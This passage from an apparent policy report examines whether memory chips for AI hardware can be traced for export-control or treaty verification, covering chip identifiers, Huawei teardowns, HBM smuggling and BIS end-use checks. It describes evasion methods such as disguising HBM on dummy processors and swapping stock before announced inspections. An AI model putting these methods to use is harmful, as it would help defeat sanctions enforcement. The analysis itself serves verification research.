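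DRAM cells don't settle at a value in this way, so the SRAM tests can't be applied to them directly. Talukder and colleagues mention that a recycled DRAM chip in their experiments was about 8% more vulnerable to Rowhammer than a new one. That difference is probably too small to identify a single used chip, because new chips also vary. Laboratories can look for traces of old solder or damage under a microscope or with X-rays, but this takes expensive equipment and expert time. Some electrical ageing tests use up months or years of the chip's life. The cheapest clue may be the date code, if nobody has altered it. A 2020 chip on a module sold as new in 2026 is worth asking about, though it may have been stored unused in a warehouse.

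Memory makers could build in a better test for recycled chips, using circuits that change predictably with use. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reports that such circuits can detect a recycled chip with more than 99% accuracy after a month of moderate use. The researchers knew of no systems that included them. If a treaty required such circuits in new DRAM, they would help with chips recovered in the 2030s but not with the DDR4 now coming out of data centres.

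### What each identifier can prove

No identifier shows who owned a chip earlier, so a serial number or fingerprint can be traced to an earlier owner only if someone recorded it while that owner had the chip, and kept the record. The table assumes that nobody has altered the identifier.

| Identifier | Maker | Batch | Individual chip | Earlier use | Earlier owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box or reel label | Yes | Yes, until someone repacks the chips | No | No | No |
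| Package marking | Usually | Sometimes | No | No, though a date code shows age | No |
| Die marking and design | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SPD data | Yes, of the module and usually its chips | Week of assembly | No, only the module | Only with a record | Only with a record |
| Maker's code in the chip | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Serial number in the chip | Yes, with the maker's code | With the maker's records | Yes, if unique | Only with a record | Only with a record |
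| Errors from early reading | Yes, for types with a trained model | No | No | No | No |
| Rowhammer fingerprint | Only with a stored fingerprint | Only with a stored fingerprint | Modules so far, not single chips | Only with a record | Only with a record |
| Ageing test | No | No | No | Unproven for DRAM | No |

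## What have investigators learned when restricted memory turned up where it should not?

Most public investigations of restricted memory have identified who made the chip but not who sold it to its present owner, which is much harder to find out. The best-known cases involve Huawei, which Samsung and SK hynix say they have not supplied since American sanctions took full effect in 2020.

### Korean memory in Huawei's phones

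In September 2023, TechInsights took apart Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro for Bloomberg News and found LPDDR5 and flash storage from SK hynix. It identified the DRAM from its die, the H583TD64M. TechInsights' *SK hynix Powers Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (2023) lists earlier phones with the same die, starting with a Lenovo model in 2021 and a Xiaomi model in 2022. Two other Huawei phones had used it earlier in 2023, the first in April, about five months before the teardown.

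SK hynix said it did no business with Huawei and had not known its chips were in the phone. It immediately reported the finding to the US Commerce Department and opened an inquiry, according to Daum News' *SK hynix denies chip supply to China’s Huawei*. Its vice chairman, Park Jung-ho, repeated the denial a week later, as The Korea Times' *SK hynix did not supply chips to Huawei* (2023) reported. More than three years on, the company does not appear to have published the result of the inquiry. Samsung faced similar questions about chips in Huawei phones and also denied any trade with Huawei since the sanctions, according to Daum News' *Samsung Electronics denies business ties with Huawei*.

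Huawei kept using Korean DRAM after the publicity. TechInsights identified the DRAM in the later Pura 70 Ultra as Korean, although the memory packages had no markings to show who had made them. The Mate 70 Pro followed in November 2024 with 12 GB of SK hynix DRAM, and the more expensive Pro Plus had 16 GB. Silicon UK's *Huawei’s Latest Premium Phones Use South Korean Memory Chips* reports that TechInsights' analysts were surprised, because they had expected Huawei to use CXMT's memory, as it had in another phone that October. SK hynix replied that it had suspended all transactions with Huawei when the restrictions began.

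### Why old stock and new diversion look alike

Asia Business Daily's *'SK Bandochae' in Huawei's New Phone... Samsung Memory Can't Be Assured Either* offered two explanations for the chips in the Mate 60 Pro. Huawei might have bought them before the sanctions took effect or obtained them later through distributors in China. TechInsights would have found the same die in either case, so its finding can't distinguish between the two explanations.

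The die's history makes the first explanation somewhat less likely. TechInsights first saw the die in a 2021 phone, so Huawei could have bought it directly before the sanctions only if SK hynix was already selling it in 2020. That is possible, because phone makers order parts months before a launch.

The Mate 70 is harder to explain this way. Silicon UK says its flash storage was made with a 14-nanometre process that uses extreme ultraviolet light. The article probably means the DRAM, since SK hynix uses such a process for DRAM and began mass production with it only in 2021. If so, Huawei can't have bought those chips from SK hynix before the sanctions.

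The stock could also have belonged to somebody else. Suppose a Chinese distributor legally bought LPDDR5 in 2021 for a phone maker whose sales then fell, stored it for two years and sold it to Huawei. Those chips would be both old stock and diverted goods. SK hynix could truthfully deny having supplied Huawei, and its records would show an ordinary sale.

A date code from 2022 on the packages would rule out a purchase before the sanctions, and a lot number might let SK hynix look up the lot's first buyer. Neither SK hynix nor TechInsights appears to have published such a trace.

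Tracing the part was harder because Lenovo and Xiaomi could buy it legally. It would not have been suspicious in a Chinese warehouse, only inside a Huawei phone. The amounts may also have been large. If Huawei sold ten million phones with 12 GB each, they contained 120 PB of DRAM, more than fifteen times what 10,000 Qualcomm AI200 cards need. That much memory could have reached a company under sanctions without any public account of who sold it.

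### What the December 2024 rule covers

HBM is simpler in one respect, because the United States restricts exports to all of China, not only to named buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the rule also applies to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, so Huawei can't buy through a subsidiary in Vietnam. The rule covers Samsung and SK hynix because they make their memory with American equipment.

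The rule measures HBM by bandwidth density, which is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. A stack that moves 400 gigabytes a second and covers 100 square millimetres has a density of 4. An exporter needs a licence for China when the density is above 2, and BIS normally refuses. If the density is below 3.3, an exporter that meets certain conditions can use a licence exception. CSIS says the countrywide control begins at 3.3, which is roughly how the two limits work in practice. HBM2, introduced in 2016, can still go to China under supervision, but HBM2E and everything newer can't.

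BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets conditions that come close to a chain-of-custody record for a single step. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory itself, and the exporter must send it straight to the packaging plant. Sales to distributors are not allowed. A plant owned by a company from outside a group of trusted countries must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the memory stacks in them. A shortfall of more than 1% blocks further shipments until the exporter explains it, and an exporter who can't explain it must report to BIS within 60 days.

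That rule is much stricter than anything in the ordinary DRAM trade, but its 1% threshold would still let 1,000 stacks go missing from a shipment of 100,000. Those would be enough for 125 processors with eight stacks each.

The exclusion for HBM packaged with a processor has caused more trouble. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, the rule excludes HBM that is already in such a package, and regulators judge the package by its computing performance instead. The exclusion is sensible because nearly every AI chip contains HBM and separate limits already cover those chips. It applies only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing", so HBM fixed to a die that merely controls the memory remains restricted.

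### Korean HBM in Huawei's AI processors

By August 2025, TechInsights had a sample of Huawei's Ascend 910C, then Huawei's leading AI processor, and announced that it had completed its first analyses (TechInsights, 2025). It made the main findings public in October. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the processor dies came from TSMC and the memory from Samsung and SK hynix. A longer copy of the story on a Chinese-language forum, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the memory was HBM2E and that the Samsung and SK hynix parts were in different samples. Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, which came during a national holiday.

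The memory might have reached China before the rule existed. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* takes the findings as a sign that Huawei was using up a stockpile, and there is good independent evidence that it had one. In August 2024, four months before the rule, three sources told Reuters that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were hoarding Samsung's HBM because they expected restrictions. Investor.bg's *Китайски компании трупат запаси от чипове на Samsung*, which relays the Reuters story, reports that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. One source said that Huawei was already using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend processors, more than a year before the teardown confirmed Samsung's part in the supply.

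The most detailed estimate of the stockpile comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C processors. It attributes 11.4 million of these stacks to Samsung, including 7 million shipped in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. According to the paper, Samsung sold the memory to other Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei.

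These figures are estimates, and 7 million stacks in one month seems high. At 16 GB per stack, a common size for HBM2E, 13 million stacks hold 208 PB. With an error of 0.1%, a balance of all HBM made this year could detect a loss of about 13 PB. So if the estimates are even roughly right, a verifier who counted HBM would easily have noticed this memory leaving. The verifier would have found sales to Chinese companies, but the December rule did not yet forbid those sales.

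It is not known whether all the memory in the 910C came from that stockpile. TechInsights' public findings identify the companies that made the memory stacks but not those that sold them. If an inspector could read the manufacturing date in a stack's internal register and found a date in 2025, that would show the stack did not come from the stockpile.

### Memory that arrived attached to a processor

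SemiAnalysis also described a route that it said opened after the rule took effect. According to TechRadar, SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip-design company. The memory then went to China in packages with cheap processors, and buyers could recover it there.

Faraday denied breaking any export rule and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that nobody could recover an HBM unit by desoldering it.

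The case is unusual because SemiAnalysis named companies at several points along the route. Its evidence seems to come at least partly from company accounts. Patel and colleagues write that they raised the matter privately in late January 2025, about a month after enforcement began, and published it later. By September they believed the trade had stopped, because "revenue numbers" had returned to normal. That is reasonable evidence about two companies that publish their revenue, but a private company could do the same business without the sales appearing in public accounts. A drop in revenue also doesn't prove what the earlier sales were for. Patel and colleagues did not publicly trace any stack from Samsung's factory to an Ascend processor.

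It is also unclear whether the trade was illegal. SemiAnalysis treated it as a gap in the rule. TechRadar argues that the exclusion shouldn't apply, since processing is hardly the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. That seems the better reading, but regulators would have to decide how weak a processor must be to disqualify a package from the exclusion, and some legitimate products combine a modest processor with a lot of memory.

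The route apparently reopened or never closed. In February 2026, according to TechRadar, the publication AI Frontiers still described it as apparently contained. Then on 2 November, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that smugglers were using the same kind of disguise for Samsung and SK hynix memory, this time including HBM3E, which is two generations newer than the HBM2E in the Ascend 910C.

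The Information's account rests mostly on unnamed people in the trade. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* describes two of them, a smuggler who owns a chip-design firm and a broker in Shenzhen. Other sources, who know Huawei's supply chain, told The Information that Huawei expected its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, to rely heavily on Korean HBM. According to SBS News' *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*, Huawei had also advised some customers to find the memory themselves.

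The broker said that the price of one HBM3E stack in China had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. A processor needs six to eight stacks, so the memory alone would cost $24,000–32,000. The general shortage has also multiplied memory prices, so this increase does not measure how well export controls are working. People in the trade also have reasons to exaggerate. But the broker's claim that demand is strong fits a 2025 prediction by Patel and colleagues that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM before it ran out of processors.

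SK hynix told The Information that it complied with American and South Korean export law and had not supplied Huawei since 2020. A Russian-language summary, *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай*, says there is no evidence that either Korean company sold directly to Huawei. It adds that brokers also sell memory from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock from cancelled projects.

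Nobody appears to have published a shipping record, a total number of stacks or evidence of a seized package. Huawei plans to release the 960DT in early 2027, and a teardown could then test part of the story. If the teardown found HBM3E that Samsung or SK hynix had made in 2026, a stockpile from before the rule couldn't explain it.

Encouragingly for enforcement, the smuggler told The Information that he planned to sell most of his company next year because the authorities were likely to notice how many others now used the same route. He apparently considered a small trade fairly safe.

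### What South Korean customs found

Several reports on The Information's story cite South Korean customs figures that are easy to misread as evidence of HBM smuggling. The Korea Customs Service found trade-security violations worth 770.3 billion won between January and May 2026, more than the 655.6 billion won for all of 2025. The Korea Times' *Customs agency uncovers $503 mil. worth of trade security violations* (2026) converts the 2026 figure to $503 million. The Russian summary gives about $560 million, presumably at a different exchange rate.

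Most of that money, 527.3 billion won, comes from twenty cases in which companies passed off foreign goods as Korean. Those cases had nothing to do with restricted technology. The remaining eleven, worth 243 billion won, involved strategic goods, which need an export licence, or false export declarations.

The individual cases in *Trade security violations hit record high* (이, 2026) don't include HBM either. In the largest, six companies declared 476.8 billion won of battery-making equipment for countries where they needed no permit, then sent it elsewhere. In another, a company exported 816 AI servers worth 250 billion won without licences. A customs officer looking for shipments of memory chips would not have found the memory inside those servers.

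These values don't fit the categories neatly, since the servers alone are worth more than the 243 billion won given for all strategic goods. Seoul Shinmun's *전략물자 불법수출 4년 새 134배…김도읍 의원 “대응역량 강화 시급* (2026) gives a later and much higher figure of 819.9 billion won for illegal exports of strategic goods in the first eight months of 2026. Customs may have found much more over the summer, or this total may include the battery equipment. Either way, the sums depend heavily on one or two large cases and on how officials classify them.

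At the Korea Times' exchange rate, the 243 billion won is about $159 million. If all of it was HBM3E at the Shenzhen price, a generous assumption, it would amount to some 40,000 stacks, enough for 5,000 processors with eight stacks each. That would be a large cluster by the standards of the draft treaty discussed earlier, but only about 0.3% of the stacks Patel and colleagues think China had already obtained.

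### Chips in weapons used against Ukraine

Investigators have more experience with weapons, because Ukraine has recovered thousands of foreign components from missiles and drones. In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), Byrne, Somerville and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, reported at least 450 distinct foreign components in 27 Russian weapons and military systems. The KSE Institute in Kyiv counted 1,057 foreign components in 58 pieces of Russian equipment in *Russia's Military Capacity and the Role of Imported Components* (2023). Both counts include many kinds of electronics besides memory.

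Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons in war zones, traces components much as a memory verifier would have to. Its investigators photograph the markings on a component, then write to the manufacturer and ask who bought it. The manufacturer can usually name only its first customer, often a distributor, so the investigators then have to write to that customer. Each reply depends on whether the company kept suitable records and is willing to share them. The two component counts above don't measure how often this process ends at a named buyer.

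Investigators can still use the markings to answer questions that the Huawei phones left open. After a North Korean missile hit Kharkiv in January 2024, Conflict Armament Research documented more than 290 foreign components in the wreckage. It concluded from the date codes that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023. North Korea had therefore obtained some of the parts recently, while under strict international sanctions. The investigators learned this without knowing who had sold any of the components, but only after the missile had been used and they could examine the wreckage.

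### How the cases compare

| Case | Main evidence | When it became public | How far the trace got | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 60 Pro | Teardown | About five months after the first Huawei phone with the same die | Maker and die design | None known |
| Mate 70 | Teardown | Within two months of launch | Maker | None known |
| Ascend 910C | Teardown, with earlier reports from informants | Ten months after the HBM rule | Makers, and unnamed Chinese customers as the likely route | None known |
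| Packaged HBM2E | Partly company accounts | About four months after the HBM rule | A named distributor and design company, which denies wrongdoing | May have stopped further supply |
| Packaged HBM3E | Informants | 23 months after the HBM rule | Unnamed smuggler and broker | None known yet |
| AI servers from South Korea | Customs investigation | By July 2026 | An exporter that customs did not name publicly | The servers had already left |
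| North Korean missile | Wreckage | Weeks after the attack | Makers and dates of manufacture | None for that missile |

Teardowns gave the firmest evidence, but only about who made the parts. Company accounts and informants provided more information about the sellers, but their claims are harder to check. SemiAnalysis's report on packaged HBM2E is the only investigation that may have kept memory from reaching its users, and the source for that claim is SemiAnalysis itself. The firm also acted sooner after the rule than other HBM investigators did. The Korean customs cases suggest why speed matters, since an inspector who identifies an exporter after the servers have left still has to find the servers in another country.

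Timing is less of a problem for the phones than it might appear from the table. TechInsights could have examined them on the day they went on sale, but Huawei had bought the memory long before that. Any investigation that begins with a finished product starts after the purchase that a verifier wants to prevent.

The known cases also overrepresent memory that is easy to detect. TechInsights could buy a Mate 60 Pro in a shop, and Huawei advertises its AI processors to customers who might share one. The packaged HBM2E passed through companies that publish accounts, and the packaged HBM3E was discovered after so many smugglers had joined the trade that some talked to a journalist. The operator of a covert cluster sells no hardware and may need to buy memory only once, so investigators would not have most of these leads.

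## Could end-use checks follow memory through resellers?

The investigators in the Huawei cases began with a finished product and tried to work back to whoever had sold the memory. An end-use check instead begins with the sale and the buyer's declared use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes well over a thousand of these checks a year, and government auditors have examined its files, so its record gives a fair idea of how well checks could work for memory.

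### How a check works

The seller makes the first checks, comparing the buyer's name with government lists of restricted companies and looking for oddities, such as a month-old company that wants 50,000 chips. It may also ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what purpose. Anyone can sign such a statement, so it is worth little unless the buyer expects somebody to check it.

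If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which can order a pre-licence check. For this check, an official visits the buyer before anything ships to see whether the company exists and could plausibly use the goods. BIS can also order a post-shipment verification, in which an official goes to the declared address and asks to see the goods.

The Commerce Department's internal auditor has described how BIS organises these visits. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia* (2026), analysts pick out risky shipments from shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports. They notify the foreign government or the company that a visit is coming, and try to collect the invoice, the transport document and a description of the product. An export control officer, usually one who works at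 an American embassy, then makes the visit and recommends one of three ratings:

- favourable, if the buyer is using the goods as the rules require
- unfavourable, if there are signs of diversion or another violation
- unverified, if the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company or the goods

The advance notice weakens end-use checks on something as small as memory. A dishonest buyer with a few days' warning could borrow trays of the same part from a broker, and the officer would see genuine chips of the right type and quantity. Only lot or serial numbers would show that they came from a different sale.

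After an unfavourable check, BIS analysts should open a preliminary investigation and put the buyer on an internal watch list, which brings extra scrutiny to future licence applications. Unverified buyers also go on the watch list, and BIS may name them on its public Unverified List. In serious cases, BIS can add the buyer to the Entity List, which bars companies from receiving American goods without a licence. These measures make future purchases harder but do not recover chips already shipped.

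### The American record

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That was up from about 1,100 in 2022, a figure reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). Nearly all of the 1,840 checks took place after the goods had shipped. Only 54 took place before shipment, although BIS processes about 30,500 licence applications a year.

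Officers based at embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. BIS had 11 of these officers in 2022 and 2023, and Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* (2026) reports that a member of Congress still gave the number as 11 this February. In July, BIS head Kessler told Congress that 25 enforcement officials were working overseas, a figure that may include more kinds of staff, and asked for money to raise that to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He described enforcement resources as "spread too thin". If 11 officers made 88% of the checks in 2025, each made about 147, or roughly three a week.

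The auditors report results for 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 of them favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). BIS says the checks work, citing the nearly one-fifth that were not favourable. These results show that officers find problems when analysts send them to suspicious buyers, but not how much diversion the officers missed. An unverified rating may also mean only that a company had moved office.

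The auditors objected that BIS checks less than 1% of exports, too few to give any assurance of reducing the threat. BIS replied that most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its authority or pose no security risk. BIS is right that total exports are the wrong comparison, but neither side gives the number of risky shipments, which is needed to judge whether BIS checks enough of them. The auditors also concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

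The State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks weapons exports, finds problems more often. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that a little under a third of the cases the programme closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since each agency chooses its own targets and defines its own ratings. But weapons normally need an export licence, so the State Department starts with a file on nearly every legal sale, while nobody has such files for DRAM.

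Tracing memory would depend on good records, and BIS's were poor. Of 157 Russia-related checks that the auditors examined closely, 111 had no shipping papers or other supporting evidence in the case system. Analysts later produced documents for 79 of them but found nothing for seven, not even the officer's report of the visit.

Follow-up was also inconsistent. Analysts never put 15 of the 94 unverified buyers on the watch list, and they took 706 days to add one of the others. One company did not respond to a request for a visit and turned out to have no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended adding the company to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

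The public lists have also grown more slowly recently. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025. Warren opposes the administration, and Kessler points to a large rise in fines as proof of stronger enforcement. But fines on American exporters do little to stop a broker in Shenzhen, while a listing might cut off some of its suppliers. In November 2025, BIS also began a one-year suspension of a rule that extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies partly owned by listed ones. A listed company could therefore use a subsidiary as its reseller.

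### Conditions in China

American officers need Beijing's cooperation to visit a company in China for an end-use check. The two governments exchanged letters on procedures in 2004, but cooperation later broke down. Before the autumn of 2022, Beijing had not allowed any checks for more than two years, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*.

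In October 2022 BIS gave Chinese companies a reason to press their own government to allow end-use checks. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS puts the buyer on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can move the buyer to the Entity List. YMTC, a Chinese memory company that makes flash storage, was among the first affected. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) reported that BIS had listed YMTC because it could not verify the company through a check.

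The threat worked, at least for a while. BIS then completed more than 90 checks of exports to China. At the hearing in February 2026, its head of enforcement said he had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for long periods.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong together, and the numbers remain small.

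| Fiscal year | Verifications | Exports (millions) | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | about 10,300 |

Most of the verifications in the first three rows were probably in Hong Kong, since Beijing was refusing visits for much of that time. BIS managers learned from the audit that 99 of the 642 verifications in the table were still open in BIS's system, and that 23 of those had never taken place.

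An exporter that applies for an American licence to ship listed goods worth more than $50,000 to China must also obtain an end-user statement from China's commerce ministry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *China Export Control Information*. The statement is useful evidence when the suspect is a private company, but under a mutual agreement on AI computing, the ministry might be vouching for its own government's covert cluster.

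Inspectors under an agreement would need a right of entry, because the threat of being put on the US Entity List works only on companies that want American goods. A company whose cluster runs on Chinese processors and CXMT memory has little to lose from being listed.

China has a similar system. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Released the First Comprehensive Dual-use Items Export Control Regulations* (2024) explains that its commerce ministry can verify the end users of goods with both civil and military uses, and can put those who don't cooperate on a watch list. But the Chinese law firm Anli Partners' *Compliance For Exports Of Dual-Use Items To Japan* (2026) warns exporters that sales pass through so many intermediaries that the final user is hard to verify. Both sides in a US–China agreement would therefore have officials who know how to run a check, but neither has an established way to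 verify end users through long chains of resale.

### Why ordinary DRAM seldom prompts a check

American export rules cover goods that leave the United States, American-made goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods made with American technology. The Commerce Control List names the ones sensitive enough to need a licence for certain destinations. The rest are classed as EAR99, and a seller can send them to most buyers without a licence.

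HBM has its own entry on the Commerce Control List. Ordinary DDR, LPDDR and GDDR appear to have none, and sellers generally classify them as EAR99, with exceptions such as radiation-hardened chips for spacecraft. Sellers classify their own products and can ask BIS for a ruling when unsure, so checking a particular part's classification number is more reliable than going by its family name.

Much DRAM falls outside the American rules. They may not cover a chip that SK hynix makes in South Korea and sells to an ordinary Chinese phone company, although a special rule covers sales to Huawei. They normally wouldn't cover a CXMT chip sold to the same phone company.

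Where the rules do apply, an EAR99 chip needs a licence in only a few situations. These include sales to companies on the Entity List and sales where the seller knows the chip is for a foreign military-intelligence service or for certain work on weapons of mass destruction. Training a large AI model isn't on its own one of these uses, so a seller who knew only that some LPDDR5X was going into an undeclared civilian cluster might break no American export rule.

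These duties reach resellers. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes a settlement with Exyte, a German engineering company whose Shanghai branch helped move more than 800 items to the chip maker SMIC, which is on the Entity List. The items included flowmeters and voltage protectors, some of them EAR99. Exyte paid $1.5 million even though the goods had only moved from one Chinese company to another. By the same logic, a broker in Shenzhen who sells American-made DRAM to a listed company needs a US licence. Resellers must also obtain a signed statement before supplying anyone on the Unverified List, even when the sale needs no licence.

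This is hard to enforce. Exyte reported itself, which reduced the fine. A small broker has little reason to do that, and BIS has little chance of noticing the sale. A sale that needs no licence produces no application to show an official the buyer's name before the goods move. BIS analysts can, and sometimes do, choose unlicensed shipments to check from export records, but they search millions of entries largely by hand, which a senior BIS official likened to "finding a needle in a haystack". Later sales within China don't appear in American export records.

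Large shipments of far more sensitive goods have got through this system. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to use front companies in Southeast Asia to send China $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Those servers did need licences. If the charges are true, intermediaries can hide the real buyer of even expensive machines that officials are looking for.

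An agreement could require a licence for large sales of ordinary DRAM, which would give officials a record to work from. The wait would be a serious problem, because BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025, while the price of the South Korean modules that one of Seraph's clients wanted rose by half in five days. If every resale needed prior approval, most spot trading would stop or go underground. BIS has a programme that lets approved Chinese companies receive specified goods without separate licences. A similar programme could exempt large phone makers, but their surplus stock ends up with brokers.

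### What memory makers now ask their customers

Memory makers can question buyers without any export rule. In January 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had started asking buyers to name their end customers and the volumes those customers wanted. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026) relays the reason, which was to confirm that demand was genuine and prevent overbooking or stockpiling. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* reports that each company is investigating its own customers separately. According to EMSNow's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*, one customer said that the makers had become stricter and had even asked whether its own customers' demand was real.

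Distributors often had to report their customers to memory makers before, but the makers are now asking more of them, apparently without any law behind the request. This is good evidence against the objection that companies will never reveal whom they sell to. Naming customers to a memory maker is commercially risky for a distributor, because the maker could then sell to them directly. Giving the same answers to a treaty body that kept them confidential would be less risky.

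The makers have this power because memory is scarce. A customer that refuses to disclose may lose its supply and has few other suppliers to turn to. When chips were plentiful in 2023, it could have taken its order to another maker. This part of the objection seems answerable, since an agreement could make disclosure a legal condition of every sale, whether memory is scarce or plentiful.

The limits on what the makers learn would be harder to overcome. The makers can question only their direct customers, and a trading company further down the chain has no contract with Samsung. They also appear to rely on the customers' word. None of the three makers seems to have said publicly whether it verifies the names or has cut anyone off for giving false ones.

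There are no published results either. Apacer's $383 million stockpile, reported in July, suggests that a determined company could still accumulate a lot of memory half a year after the questions began. But Apacer is a real module maker with real customers, so it may have disclosed its plans and satisfied its suppliers. The questions are meant to find buyers who exaggerate how much they need. A covert cluster would need all the memory ordered for it, so its front company could give honest quantities and lie only about the use.

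### A check at each handover

If an agreement opened every large DRAM sale to inspection, including sales that needed no licence, an inspector could visit any company that handled the batch of 10,000 LPDDR5X chips described earlier. That batch passed through a distributor, a phone manufacturer, a broker and a board maker.

An inspector visiting the distributor would find 10,000 chips on a shelf and a matching invoice. The result would be favourable but reveal almost nothing, because the chips would not have an end user yet. If asked to name one in advance, the distributor would have to guess. An inspector who returned after the sale would find the chips gone and another invoice.

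The phone manufacturer is a better place to look. It has a factory, so the inspector can judge whether 10,000 chips are a sensible order. A visit before the company cut production would find nothing wrong. A later visit could compare the number of phones built with the number of chips received and ask where the other 4,000 went, but the 6,000 chips that were used would be in phones that customers had taken home. Post-shipment visits work best for machines that stay where they were installed. Once a component has been sold inside a product, the inspector has only the factory's records.

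The broker's customer may be another broker, who can truthfully declare that the chips are for resale. The inspector then has to visit the next company, which may be in another country whose government must be notified first. If each visit takes 60 days to arrange, following a batch through four brokers takes eight months, and a workshop could have soldered the chips to cards long before then.

Module makers pose the opposite problem, because they have too many end users instead of none. A production run of 50,000 memory modules might be sold through online shops to thousands of people, nearly all of them upgrading a computer. An inspectorate could not visit them all, and would learn little if it did. Large orders of server modules are easier to check because they go to data centres with fixed addresses, where an inspector can count the modules and read their SPD data. A covert buyer who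 knew this would order ordinary modules in smaller lots and remove the chips.

An inspector who checked the board maker would find the end use, 5,000 chips going onto 250 AI cards, and could ask who had bought the cards. From then on, the verifier would be following accelerators and would no longer need to track the memory. If the board maker was already on a register of companies that build accelerators, tracking the memory would have added nothing. If it wasn't, the chips would have led the inspector to a previously unknown factory, which would be a real success. But that lead depends on the broker naming the board maker truthfully.

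### The chance of catching a diverted consignment

Inspectors can't visit every buyer, so the buyer's risk depends on how many consignments they check. Suppose they choose a fraction *f* of all consignments at random, and a covert buyer diverts *k* of them. Each diverted consignment has a chance of 1 − *f* of escaping, so the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance that inspectors check at least one is therefore:

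1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If inspectors check 2% of consignments at random, the chance that they check at least one of 20 diverted consignments is 33%. The buyer would receive all 20 uninspected about two times out of three.

BIS checked 0.0097% of exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, which would give about a 0.2% chance of checking at least one of 20 consignments. This understates the chance for suspicious shipments, because BIS analysts select those and skip harmless goods such as soybeans. If only one export in a hundred deserved attention and every check fell on one of those, *f* would be about 1% and the chance would rise to 18%.

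A check can also miss a false statement. If officers recognise a diversion with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Nobody seems to have published a value for *d*, and it probably varies a great deal between careless and well-run front companies. The table gives results for *d* = 1/2 and *d* = 1/5.

| Diverted consignments | Share checked | Chance of at least one check | Chance of detection if officers catch half | Chance of detection if officers catch one-fifth |
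|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 large | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.0097% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 18% | 8% |
| 20 | 20% | 99% | 88% | 56% |
| 200 small | 2% | 98% | 87% | 55% |
| 200 small | 0.1% | 18% | 10% | 4% |

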